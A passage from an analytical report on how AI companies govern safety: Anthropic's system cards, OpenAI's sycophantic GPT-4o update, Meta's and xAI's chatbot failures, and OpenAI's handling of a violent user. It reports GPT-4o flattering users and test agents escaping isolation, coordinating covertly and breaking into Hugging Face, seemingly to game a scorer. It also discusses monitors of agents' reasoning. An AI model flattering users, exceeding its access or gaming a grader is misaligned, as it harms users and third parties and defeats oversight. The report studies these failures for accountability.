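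This scheme suits the hypothetical voice companion better than any frontier threshold does, and it applies even if no one misuses the product. An analyst using it would have to consider users' mental health and independence and, when assessing duration and scale, how a year of daily use affects a large number of people.

But the scheme only guides analysis. It sets no level of loneliness or dependence at which Anthropic must change a product, and it gives nobody the power to stop a launch. It affects decisions mainly through the Usage Policy, which it helps to shape, according to C# Corner. That policy binds customers and users, so it is less useful when Anthropic's own model causes the harm.

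### One system card, several kinds of test

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, shows how the two arrangements connect. The table sorts the card's main safety tests by the formal decision each one informs.

| Subject of the test | Formal decision it feeds | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Scaling-policy thresholds | Treated as able to help with known weapons, but not new ones |
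| Automation of AI research | Scaling-policy threshold | Far from replacing Anthropic's researchers; no sustained doubling of progress |
| Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Scaling-policy risk assessment | Low risk |
| Cyberattacks | Compliance framework only | Equal to or better than Mythos 5.1; Anthropic temporarily widened its safety margin |
| Covert influence campaigns | Compliance framework only | More capable than Opus 5, slightly less than Mythos 5.1 |
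| Harmful requests under the Usage Policy | None; reported only | Slightly worse than Opus 5 on single requests, mixed in longer conversations |
| Child safety and mental health | None; reported only | Comparable to Opus 5 |
| Election integrity | None; reported only | Slightly lower than Opus 5, within the margin of error |
| Political even-handedness | None; reported only | Slightly better than Opus 5 |

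"Reported only" means that neither framework has a threshold for the subject. Staff may well act on the results, for instance by retraining the model or changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model in its own app.

Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives more detail on the size of those instructions' effect. Staff sent the model clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the developer interface, with no system prompt, 94.67% of the replies were harmless, compared with 99.53% in the Claude app. Harmful replies were therefore about eleven times as common through the developer interface. Opus 5 did better through the developer interface (96.34%) but worse in the app (98.54%).

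Anthropic released the model anyway, which was defensible. Most of the decline came from questions about illegal drugs, and the graders were deliberately strict. In one case the model refused to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely, and the graders still marked such procedural detail as harmful. The test also left out the monitoring that Anthropic uses in production. But Anthropic made this judgement without a published pass mark. If the share of harmless replies had fallen to 90%, neither framework would have required anyone to stop the release.

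Anthropic also handled two doubtful results for this model differently. It could not say with confidence whether the model crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it assumed the model did and applied the matching protections. In the influence-campaign test, a version of the model without safety training scored in the range for the second tier of the harmful-manipulation threshold. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test had apparently become too easy and used simulated targets instead of people. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but they would also have justified precautions, and the card's summary mentions no precautions. Unlike Microsoft and OpenAI, Anthropic has at least defined tiers for manipulation.

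A shared document makes it easier for readers, including those inside the company, to notice that a model has become both more persuasive and less reliable in long conversations, but it does not create a shared decision. Under the scaling policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve decisions about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's published rules do not require anyone to weigh the results on suicide or bias in the same way before a release. The same executives may read both sets of results, and they would probably use their discretion to hold back a model that did terribly on suicide or bias.

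### A wrong answer about voting

Mistakes about how to vote are an example of how a hazard in the "reported only" group could pass through these processes. A voter might ask Claude for a registration deadline or polling place address and get an outdated answer.

The mistake could come from outdated knowledge. Fable 5.1's training data, for example, ends in June 2026, so the model has no information about a polling place that moved in September unless it searches the web. Unlike with a harmful request, a refusal would not help much. The model has to look up the answer or send the voter to an election office.

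Voters could also get the wrong deadline from products that other companies build on the developer interface, and they would be just as likely to miss the election. Anthropic can reasonably expect these companies to add some safeguards, but they need to know which protections do not come with the model.

Anthropic does test its models on elections. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, introduced election tests with longer conversations, and Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor. Opus 5.5 scored about the same in September. Good results on such tests would not necessarily rule out the voter's problem, since a model may handle attempts to disrupt an election well and still get a registration deadline wrong.

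Neither framework would require anyone to act if the model gave a voter the wrong deadline. The error would not count as a catastrophe under the scaling policy or, being unintentional, as manipulation, and the voter would have broken no usage rule. The Safeguards team is the natural team to handle such errors because its policy work covers elections. It would need a maximum error rate for both the app and the developer interface, and a duty to fix or withdraw the answers if the model exceeded that rate.

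### From a finding to someone who can act

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for catastrophic risks. The Safeguards team handles most other harms, divided by subject, but the public documents do not name a person responsible for users' dependence on a chatbot. If a customer builds the voice companion, that customer takes on some of the responsibility. For example, Anthropic limits its own app to adults but requires businesses that serve minors to add further protections.

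Under the scaling policy, review is tied to regular Risk Reports and large increases in ability. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The second rule is useful because a company can use a strong model internally without releasing it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on review before internal deployment.

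A new memory feature on an existing model would not clearly count as either trigger. If the feature weakened the model's refusals to help with weapons, Anthropic would have to report any noteworthy change in its protections, but generally not until the next Risk Report, which could be six months away. If it only made users more attached to the companion, the policy would not apply.

The chief executive and the officer can block a model over catastrophic risk, and the board and the Trust can do so when a Risk Report needs their approval. The Safeguards team can block requests and close accounts. Anthropic has not published a rule that lets the team stop a release over a poor result on mental health or elections.

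Findings from incidents do reach the frontier assessment. Anthropic recently raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report unredacted, so people outside the group that wrote it can challenge its reasoning. Staff who suspect a breach of the scaling policy can report it anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. An employee worried about lonely users could not easily use this channel, because that concern would not involve a breach of the policy.

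## Incident reports: harm to users from ordinary model behaviour

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. This behaviour came from ordinary training and appeared without users attacking or tricking the model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its 2 May post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the company's checks.

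### How training taught GPT-4o to flatter

OpenAI builds each ChatGPT update by fine-tuning an existing base model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers to prompts with several reward signals and training it to give high-scoring kinds of answer more often. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

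OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably made sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

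OpenAI has not published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and two points higher on user feedback. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and user feedback a weight of *w*, the flattering answer scores 2*w* − 1 points higher overall. Training then favours the honest answer when *w* is below one half and the flattering answer when *w* is above one half. Several small changes could together raise *w* above one half even if each looked harmless when tested alone.

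### The checks before launch

OpenAI had several ways of checking an updated model.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers talked to the model and judged how it felt to use | Some testers said its behaviour felt slightly off |
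| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Frontier-risk tests | Severe harm such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, for potentially frontier models only | Not stated |
| Red teaming | Known and new harms, for frontier models and risky new product features | Not stated |
| A/B tests | A small number of users tried the new version, and staff compared their ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

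Only some of these checks could block a launch. OpenAI was also extending its tests of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it had used those more to track progress than to block a launch.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* and reconstructed the decision. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users who tried these preferred the answers from one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

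OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back HH, a model that scored well but made some testers uneasy. It launched the model, finishing the release on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost immediately. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A week after the release, OpenAI said that launching HH had been the wrong decision.

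The March version that OpenAI restored was still sycophantic. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March update. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

### Where the gap was

A flattering model can easily pass a test of whether it helps malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and did not require anyone to check for it before a launch, although its Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

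OpenAI also had research on emotional reliance, but acknowledged in May 2025 that this work was not yet part of its deployment process. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This was a good reason to examine any update that made people come back more often, although it does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely people may use it more.

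OpenAI's monitoring of the live product was also poorly suited to finding the problem. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when Altman received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He asked a few senior colleagues to look into it.

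For the most part, no process measured this hazard. The Model Behavior team noticed it, but its judgement could not block the launch.

The April update came ten days after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists that removal among the warning signs. Keeping the category would probably not have helped, because it covered a model's ability to change people's minds, while the updated model mostly agreed with what users already thought.

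OpenAI had seen a similar problem years earlier in another company's product. In 2020 its researchers found that some users of Replika, an app for creating AI friends that ran on OpenAI's technology, had come to depend on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the underlying model on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees disagreed about whether to allow such apps. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. That rule addressed sexual content more than dependence, and it applied to customers, so it did not require anyone at OpenAI to test ChatGPT for the same problem.

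### What a company's own post-mortem can establish

The post-mortem is strong evidence that the test was missing. OpenAI knew what its release process contained, outsiders could not easily have found out, and the company had little reason to invent such an embarrassing omission. The New York Times account, which draws on many employees, matches the post-mortem on the main sequence of events.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about what staff knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem informally and never entered it in the launch record. The difference matters because a company that missed a hazard needs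 a better test, while one that overruled a clear warning also needs to change how it makes decisions.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause was also provisional. The company published it only a week after the launch and called it an early assessment. In a Georgetown Law brief, four former US government technologists ask who authorised the release, how the update scored on internal safety measures and what score it needed. By July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

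A company cannot prove in its own post-mortem that it made the repairs, and OpenAI did not try to show in its post-mortem how many people the update had hurt. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are serious evidence of a wider problem, but the update, called HH, was available for only a few days and cannot account for all of them.

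Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy, child safety and user retention. The subpoena is only a demand for evidence, but any internal messages that investigators obtain could show how explicit the testers' warning was.

### From a promise to new tests

OpenAI's main fix was to let behaviour problems block a launch. It promised to formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality before each launch, and to stop a release based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early.

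This gives testers' impressions formal weight, which they lacked in April. But whoever makes the final decision must still be willing to act on a hunch even when the numbers are favourable, which OpenAI was not willing to do with HH.

The tests for mental health took longer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same month, acknowledged that the company's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that it had prioritised acute self-harm over other kinds of distress. For example, if a user who had not slept for two nights said he was invincible and could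 drive around the clock, ChatGPT might respond with curiosity instead of telling him to rest.

On 27 October, six months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of the default model that had replaced GPT-4o, scoring each by the percentage of its replies without disallowed content.

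| Test | Version of 15 August | Version of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health, including delusions, psychosis and mania (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm: signs of intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The August version failed nearly three quarters of the mental health test. OpenAI discovered this only after launching it, because neither of the new tests existed yet. The company had promised more than three months earlier to block launches over bad behaviour, but it still could not measure this behaviour in its main product.

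Those failure rates come from tests that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly, so they do not apply to ordinary conversations, and the low scores at the start were partly a result of the design. AI models also did the grading. In hard conversations, psychiatrists and psychologists found that the October version gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o on mental health, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on self-harm. This is a real improvement, but smaller than the one in the table. The experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

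A team from Stanford University and the children's media charity Common Sense Media also judged the new model better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab found large improvements too, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI says it has made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations, and estimates over 95% reliability on a difficult set of such conversations.

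Adding a test to the baseline ensures that someone looks at the hazard, but OpenAI did not publish a score that a model must reach. Any such limit would also have to withstand commercial pressure. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This goal is compatible with OpenAI's statement in August that it did not aim to hold people's attention, since someone can open ChatGPT every day for a few useful minutes. Still, HH had won its user trial partly because people came back to it more often.

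### A small percentage of a very large number

In October OpenAI also published its first estimates of how many users might be at risk in a given week. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Users can fall into more than one group.

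ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the estimate for emotional attachment comes to:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI's figures include some people who would have been distressed or lonely without ChatGPT, and its detection methods produce false alarms, so the figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI warns that they may change significantly as its methods improve. But they are large enough that even a small effect of ChatGPT on these users could matter a great deal.

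A single-incident threshold, like the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, could miss that effect however many people used the product. Suppose the chatbot's behaviour seriously injured one in every 10,000 of these 1.2 million people over a year, or 120 people, each in a separate conversation. If the company doubled its user base, the total would rise to 240, but the largest incident would still involve one person.

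A threshold based on rates would work better. OpenAI could, for example, require a review if an update raised the share of users showing signs of psychosis. Its A/B tests already compare users with and without an update, which would help separate the model's effect from distress that would occur anyway. Under the usual statistical conventions, a test would need roughly 34,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.14%. Errors in identifying signs of psychosis would increase that number, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could manage it. Dependence that takes a year to develop would be harder to catch, because a pre-launch trial ends long before then.

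### Meta's rules for conversations with children

OpenAI had no test for the behaviour that caused trouble. Meta staff had reviewed the behaviour and written rules that allowed it.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It listed which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules also allowed a chatbot to admire the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

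This was close to ordinary trust-and-safety work, with ethical review included. The reviewers correctly examined what the model itself would write, not only users' misconduct. Someone had evidently thought closely enough about the subject to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable compliments to a child, but the standard they set was appalling.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and said that Meta's policies prohibited sexualised content about children. At the very least, Meta's review failed badly, because several departments signed off on the document and Meta changed it only after a journalist found the passages. A bad example could slip through in such a long document, though, and the list of approvers does not show that each of them read that page.

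Court records support the view that Meta made a deliberate choice about the wider product. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over child safety in 2023 and won access to its chatbot records in November 2025 over the company's objections, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) carries Reuters' account of messages the state then made public. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions that were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them.

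Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to have accepted some limits. One employee reported that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. But according to a summary of a February meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls, and one said staff had "pushed hard" for them. The employees also wrote that colleagues were building romantic chatbots that minors could use.

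The messages show that safety staff saw the danger of romantic chatbots, and that employees at the time believed Zuckerberg had turned down one of their main protections. Meta's leaders would have learned little from another test or shared committee that they had not already heard. However, the filing contains no messages by Zuckerberg, and Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. The messages also do not show who wrote the passage on "sensual" conversations.

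The New Mexico case went to trial in February 2026. In its opening statement, Meta argued that it had repeatedly warned the public that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). That defence makes some sense when a filter misses a stranger's message, but much less when the company's own rules allow a chatbot's reply. In January, Meta had suspended teenagers' access to AI companions until it could build a new version.

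### Grok's sexualised images of real people

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI built its image-editing tools into X, the social network he also owned. People could then post a photograph and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress the person in it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

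Users requested these images, often to humiliate real people, so this was misuse, unlike GPT-4o's flattery. Trust-and-safety teams also know this hazard well, and most large AI companies restrict sexual images of real people.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's filters found child abuse material mostly by matching it against a database of known images, so they would not detect a newly generated picture.

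xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

Neither company appears to have assessed the combined product properly. Under EU law, X must publish a yearly assessment of the risks of its service. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X's staff knew about the danger but had no reliable way to reach the people who controlled the model.

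But xAI had also deliberately loosened its rules. It originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer 2025 that had changed, and one worker on the image generator said it was acceptable to label AI-made nude images. The same worker estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. Musk was promoting a new measure of success, the number of seconds people spent talking to the chatbot.

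The company applied the same thinking to its AI companions, instructing one of them, Ani, to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Those instructions encourage the emotional entanglement that Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy is supposed to prevent.

Much of this account comes from former employees who asked for anonymity, and neither xAI nor Musk answered the Post's detailed questions. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, a source said Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images and that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal. His statement does not contradict the estimate of 23,000, because an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

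The evidence for a deliberate choice is strongest for sexual images of adults. No published document shows that anyone at xAI approved sexual images of children, and managers seem more likely to have accepted a risk they had heard about than to have wanted that result. Vergnolle is more critical, arguing that the company removed its guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

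In mid-January 2026, xAI said it had blocked users on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Bloomberg Government, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). The Post found that US users could still make such images in the separate Grok app. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok's website months later, and that they disappeared after journalists asked about them.

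Regulators have focused on the missing assessment. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is investigating a similar question and had reached no finding by its latest October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). A required assessment would have given X's staff a place to record their warnings, but it might not have changed the launch, because they had already warned their managers directly.

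## Incident reports: warnings from users' chats and tests inside the company

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible links to violence. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school before killing herself.

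GPT-4o learned to flatter users during training, and OpenAI had no release test for this. However, OpenAI staff were looking for violent users, and they identified the shooter eight months before the shooting.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI confirmed the ban later in February, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard, about a dozen employees had debated whether to act on the posts. Some thought the posts pointed to real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

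CP24 describes a letter in which Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, explained the decision to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Reviewers had considered a police referral in June but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar had also evaded the systems meant to keep banned users out and opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police released her name. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, a direct contact for Canadian police and a stronger referral protocol. She wrote that OpenAI would report the June account under that protocol if it found the account today.

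In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and the families of seven victims sued. According to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective product. People who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in September. Their main new allegation is that the company's public relations and policy staff overruled its investigators, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that such considerations played any part.

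| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account in June 2025 and did not tell the police | OpenAI admits it |
| OpenAI missed the second account until after the shooting | OpenAI admits it |
| About a dozen employees debated the posts, and some urged leaders to alert the authorities | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
| Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police | The plaintiffs allege it |
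| The global affairs team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them, and Altman ratified the decision | The plaintiffs allege it; Kwon says Lehane had no part in the decision |
| GPT-4o reinforced and elaborated on the shooter's violent thoughts | The plaintiffs allege it |

### Threshold, authority or division

The best evidence that the threshold was at fault is OpenAI's admission that the same conversations would now lead to a report. But O'Leary said this with hindsight and under pressure from ministers, and the public wording of the rule has hardly changed. Reviewers in June 2025 looked for credible and imminent planning, while the new protocol refers to "an imminent and credible risk". A risk is easier to establish than a plan, but outsiders cannot see what else is different.

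The word "imminent" is also a problem, because the shooting came eight months after the ban. The reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent and still have missed the danger.

Employees may also have lacked the authority to act. If the Journal's account is right, some of those who saw the posts wanted to tell the police but needed their leaders' agreement. The September complaints describe something worse, a safety decision made by people responsible for the company's image. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane. His denial, as Bond reports it, leaves open whether the investigators recommended a referral and, if they did, who turned it down. The investigators may also have disagreed among themselves.

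The division between teams is the weakest of the three explanations. Detecting the account, reviewing it, banning it and deciding on a referral are all trust-and-safety work, and nothing in these reports suggests that a responsible-AI or frontier team had information that trust and safety lacked.

The division of review work between teams may matter more for what the chatbot wrote than for what the user wrote. If GPT-4o did encourage violent thoughts, banning one user did not prevent it from doing the same with others. Staff who read the transcripts were well placed to notice any such encouragement, but their task was to judge the user. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and that he does not think the law should treat chatbots as defective products. Even if he is right about the law, OpenAI would want GPT-4o's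 developers to see what the model had written.

The ban was also a poor remedy. A ban works well enough against a spammer, who needs the account, but someone planning violence can continue without a chatbot or, as happened here, open another account that nobody links to the first.

### The privacy case for a high threshold

OpenAI says it alerts the authorities only when a risk is imminent because broader alerts could cause unintended harm. It also wants to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who are not dangerous. Many people write crime fiction, vent about a colleague or confess to violent thoughts that frighten them. An unexpected police visit could traumatize them, and people may stop asking for help if they fear one.

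The numbers make this argument stronger. Suppose that 80 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users are planning a serious attack. An invented detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users. It would flag:

- 0.9 × 80 = 72 people who are planning an attack;
- 800,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 8,000 people who are not.

Fewer than 1% of the alerts would concern a real plan. If OpenAI passed them all to the police, it would expose thousands of innocent people's private conversations and overwhelm officers with false alarms.

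But the June account was well past this stage, since reviewers had examined it and about a dozen employees had reportedly argued over it. The calculation is a strong reason to have people review what the detector flags before the police are contacted, but a much weaker reason to require proof of an imminent plan once several of those people are alarmed.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, argues that companies cannot be trusted to set their own thresholds and wants a national minimum standard for reporting. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also favours mandatory reporting, because the people who now oversee the safety systems profit from the product. A legal duty would make it harder for executives to overrule a worried investigator. It could also lead companies to report almost everything to protect themselves, so the wording of the threshold would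 still matter a great deal.

### A break-in during a safety test

The second case began with a safety test that OpenAI was running in July 2026 to measure how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant the AI agents to work separately in an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

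The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

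The investigators looked mostly at the agents' conduct from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted in its report. The investigation therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did but little evidence of what managers did.

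For that, the main source is OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, in which OpenAI lists several chances to react sooner.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incidents |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to one of the cybersecurity tests | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
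| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and made repairs; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led back to the tests, and then to Hugging Face | Staff stopped the tests and told Hugging Face; OpenAI went public on 21 July |

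The May sighting stayed within one team. In June the information reached people who could advise on stopping the test, but they judged that it could continue. OpenAI therefore needed both to require teams to pass on such sightings and to set a firmer rule for when a test should stop.

### Who approved, reviewed and monitored the tests

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) explained the purpose of the tests but did not say who had approved them. The technical report calls the tests routine, so they probably did not need special approval.

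The tests were part of frontier-risk review, and in this case they created the danger they were meant to measure. OpenAI runs them to learn what a model can do and what safeguards it will need. For these tests, it switches off some of the protections that customers' versions have, because a model that refuses to attack anything would appear less capable than it is.

The Preparedness Framework does not easily prevent this. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, but staff have to test a model to find out whether it has. They may therefore run the most dangerous test before anyone has decided that the model needs the strongest protection. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts saw the break-in itself as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A sensible rule would be to treat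 a model as Critical until the test is over.

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in July that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review of the incident, and that the company would take the completed review to that committee and to the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. In its first disclosure, OpenAI didn't mention either of these senior safety bodies approving the tests beforehand.

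Ordinary security tools monitored the research systems, but OpenAI was not running the automated monitors best suited to the problem, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors already covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. Staff had a scientific reason to switch off refusals but apparently none to leave out the monitors, since reading the agents' reasoning would not have made the agents less capable.

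OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. But the agents often wrote openly that they were acting outside their task, so a much weaker monitor might have caught some of them.

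Since the incident, OpenAI has required these monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in the class of Astra, Sol's more powerful successor, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules would cover decisions like the one in June to let the test continue, but none of these documents shows how well they work in practice.

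### California's lawsuit

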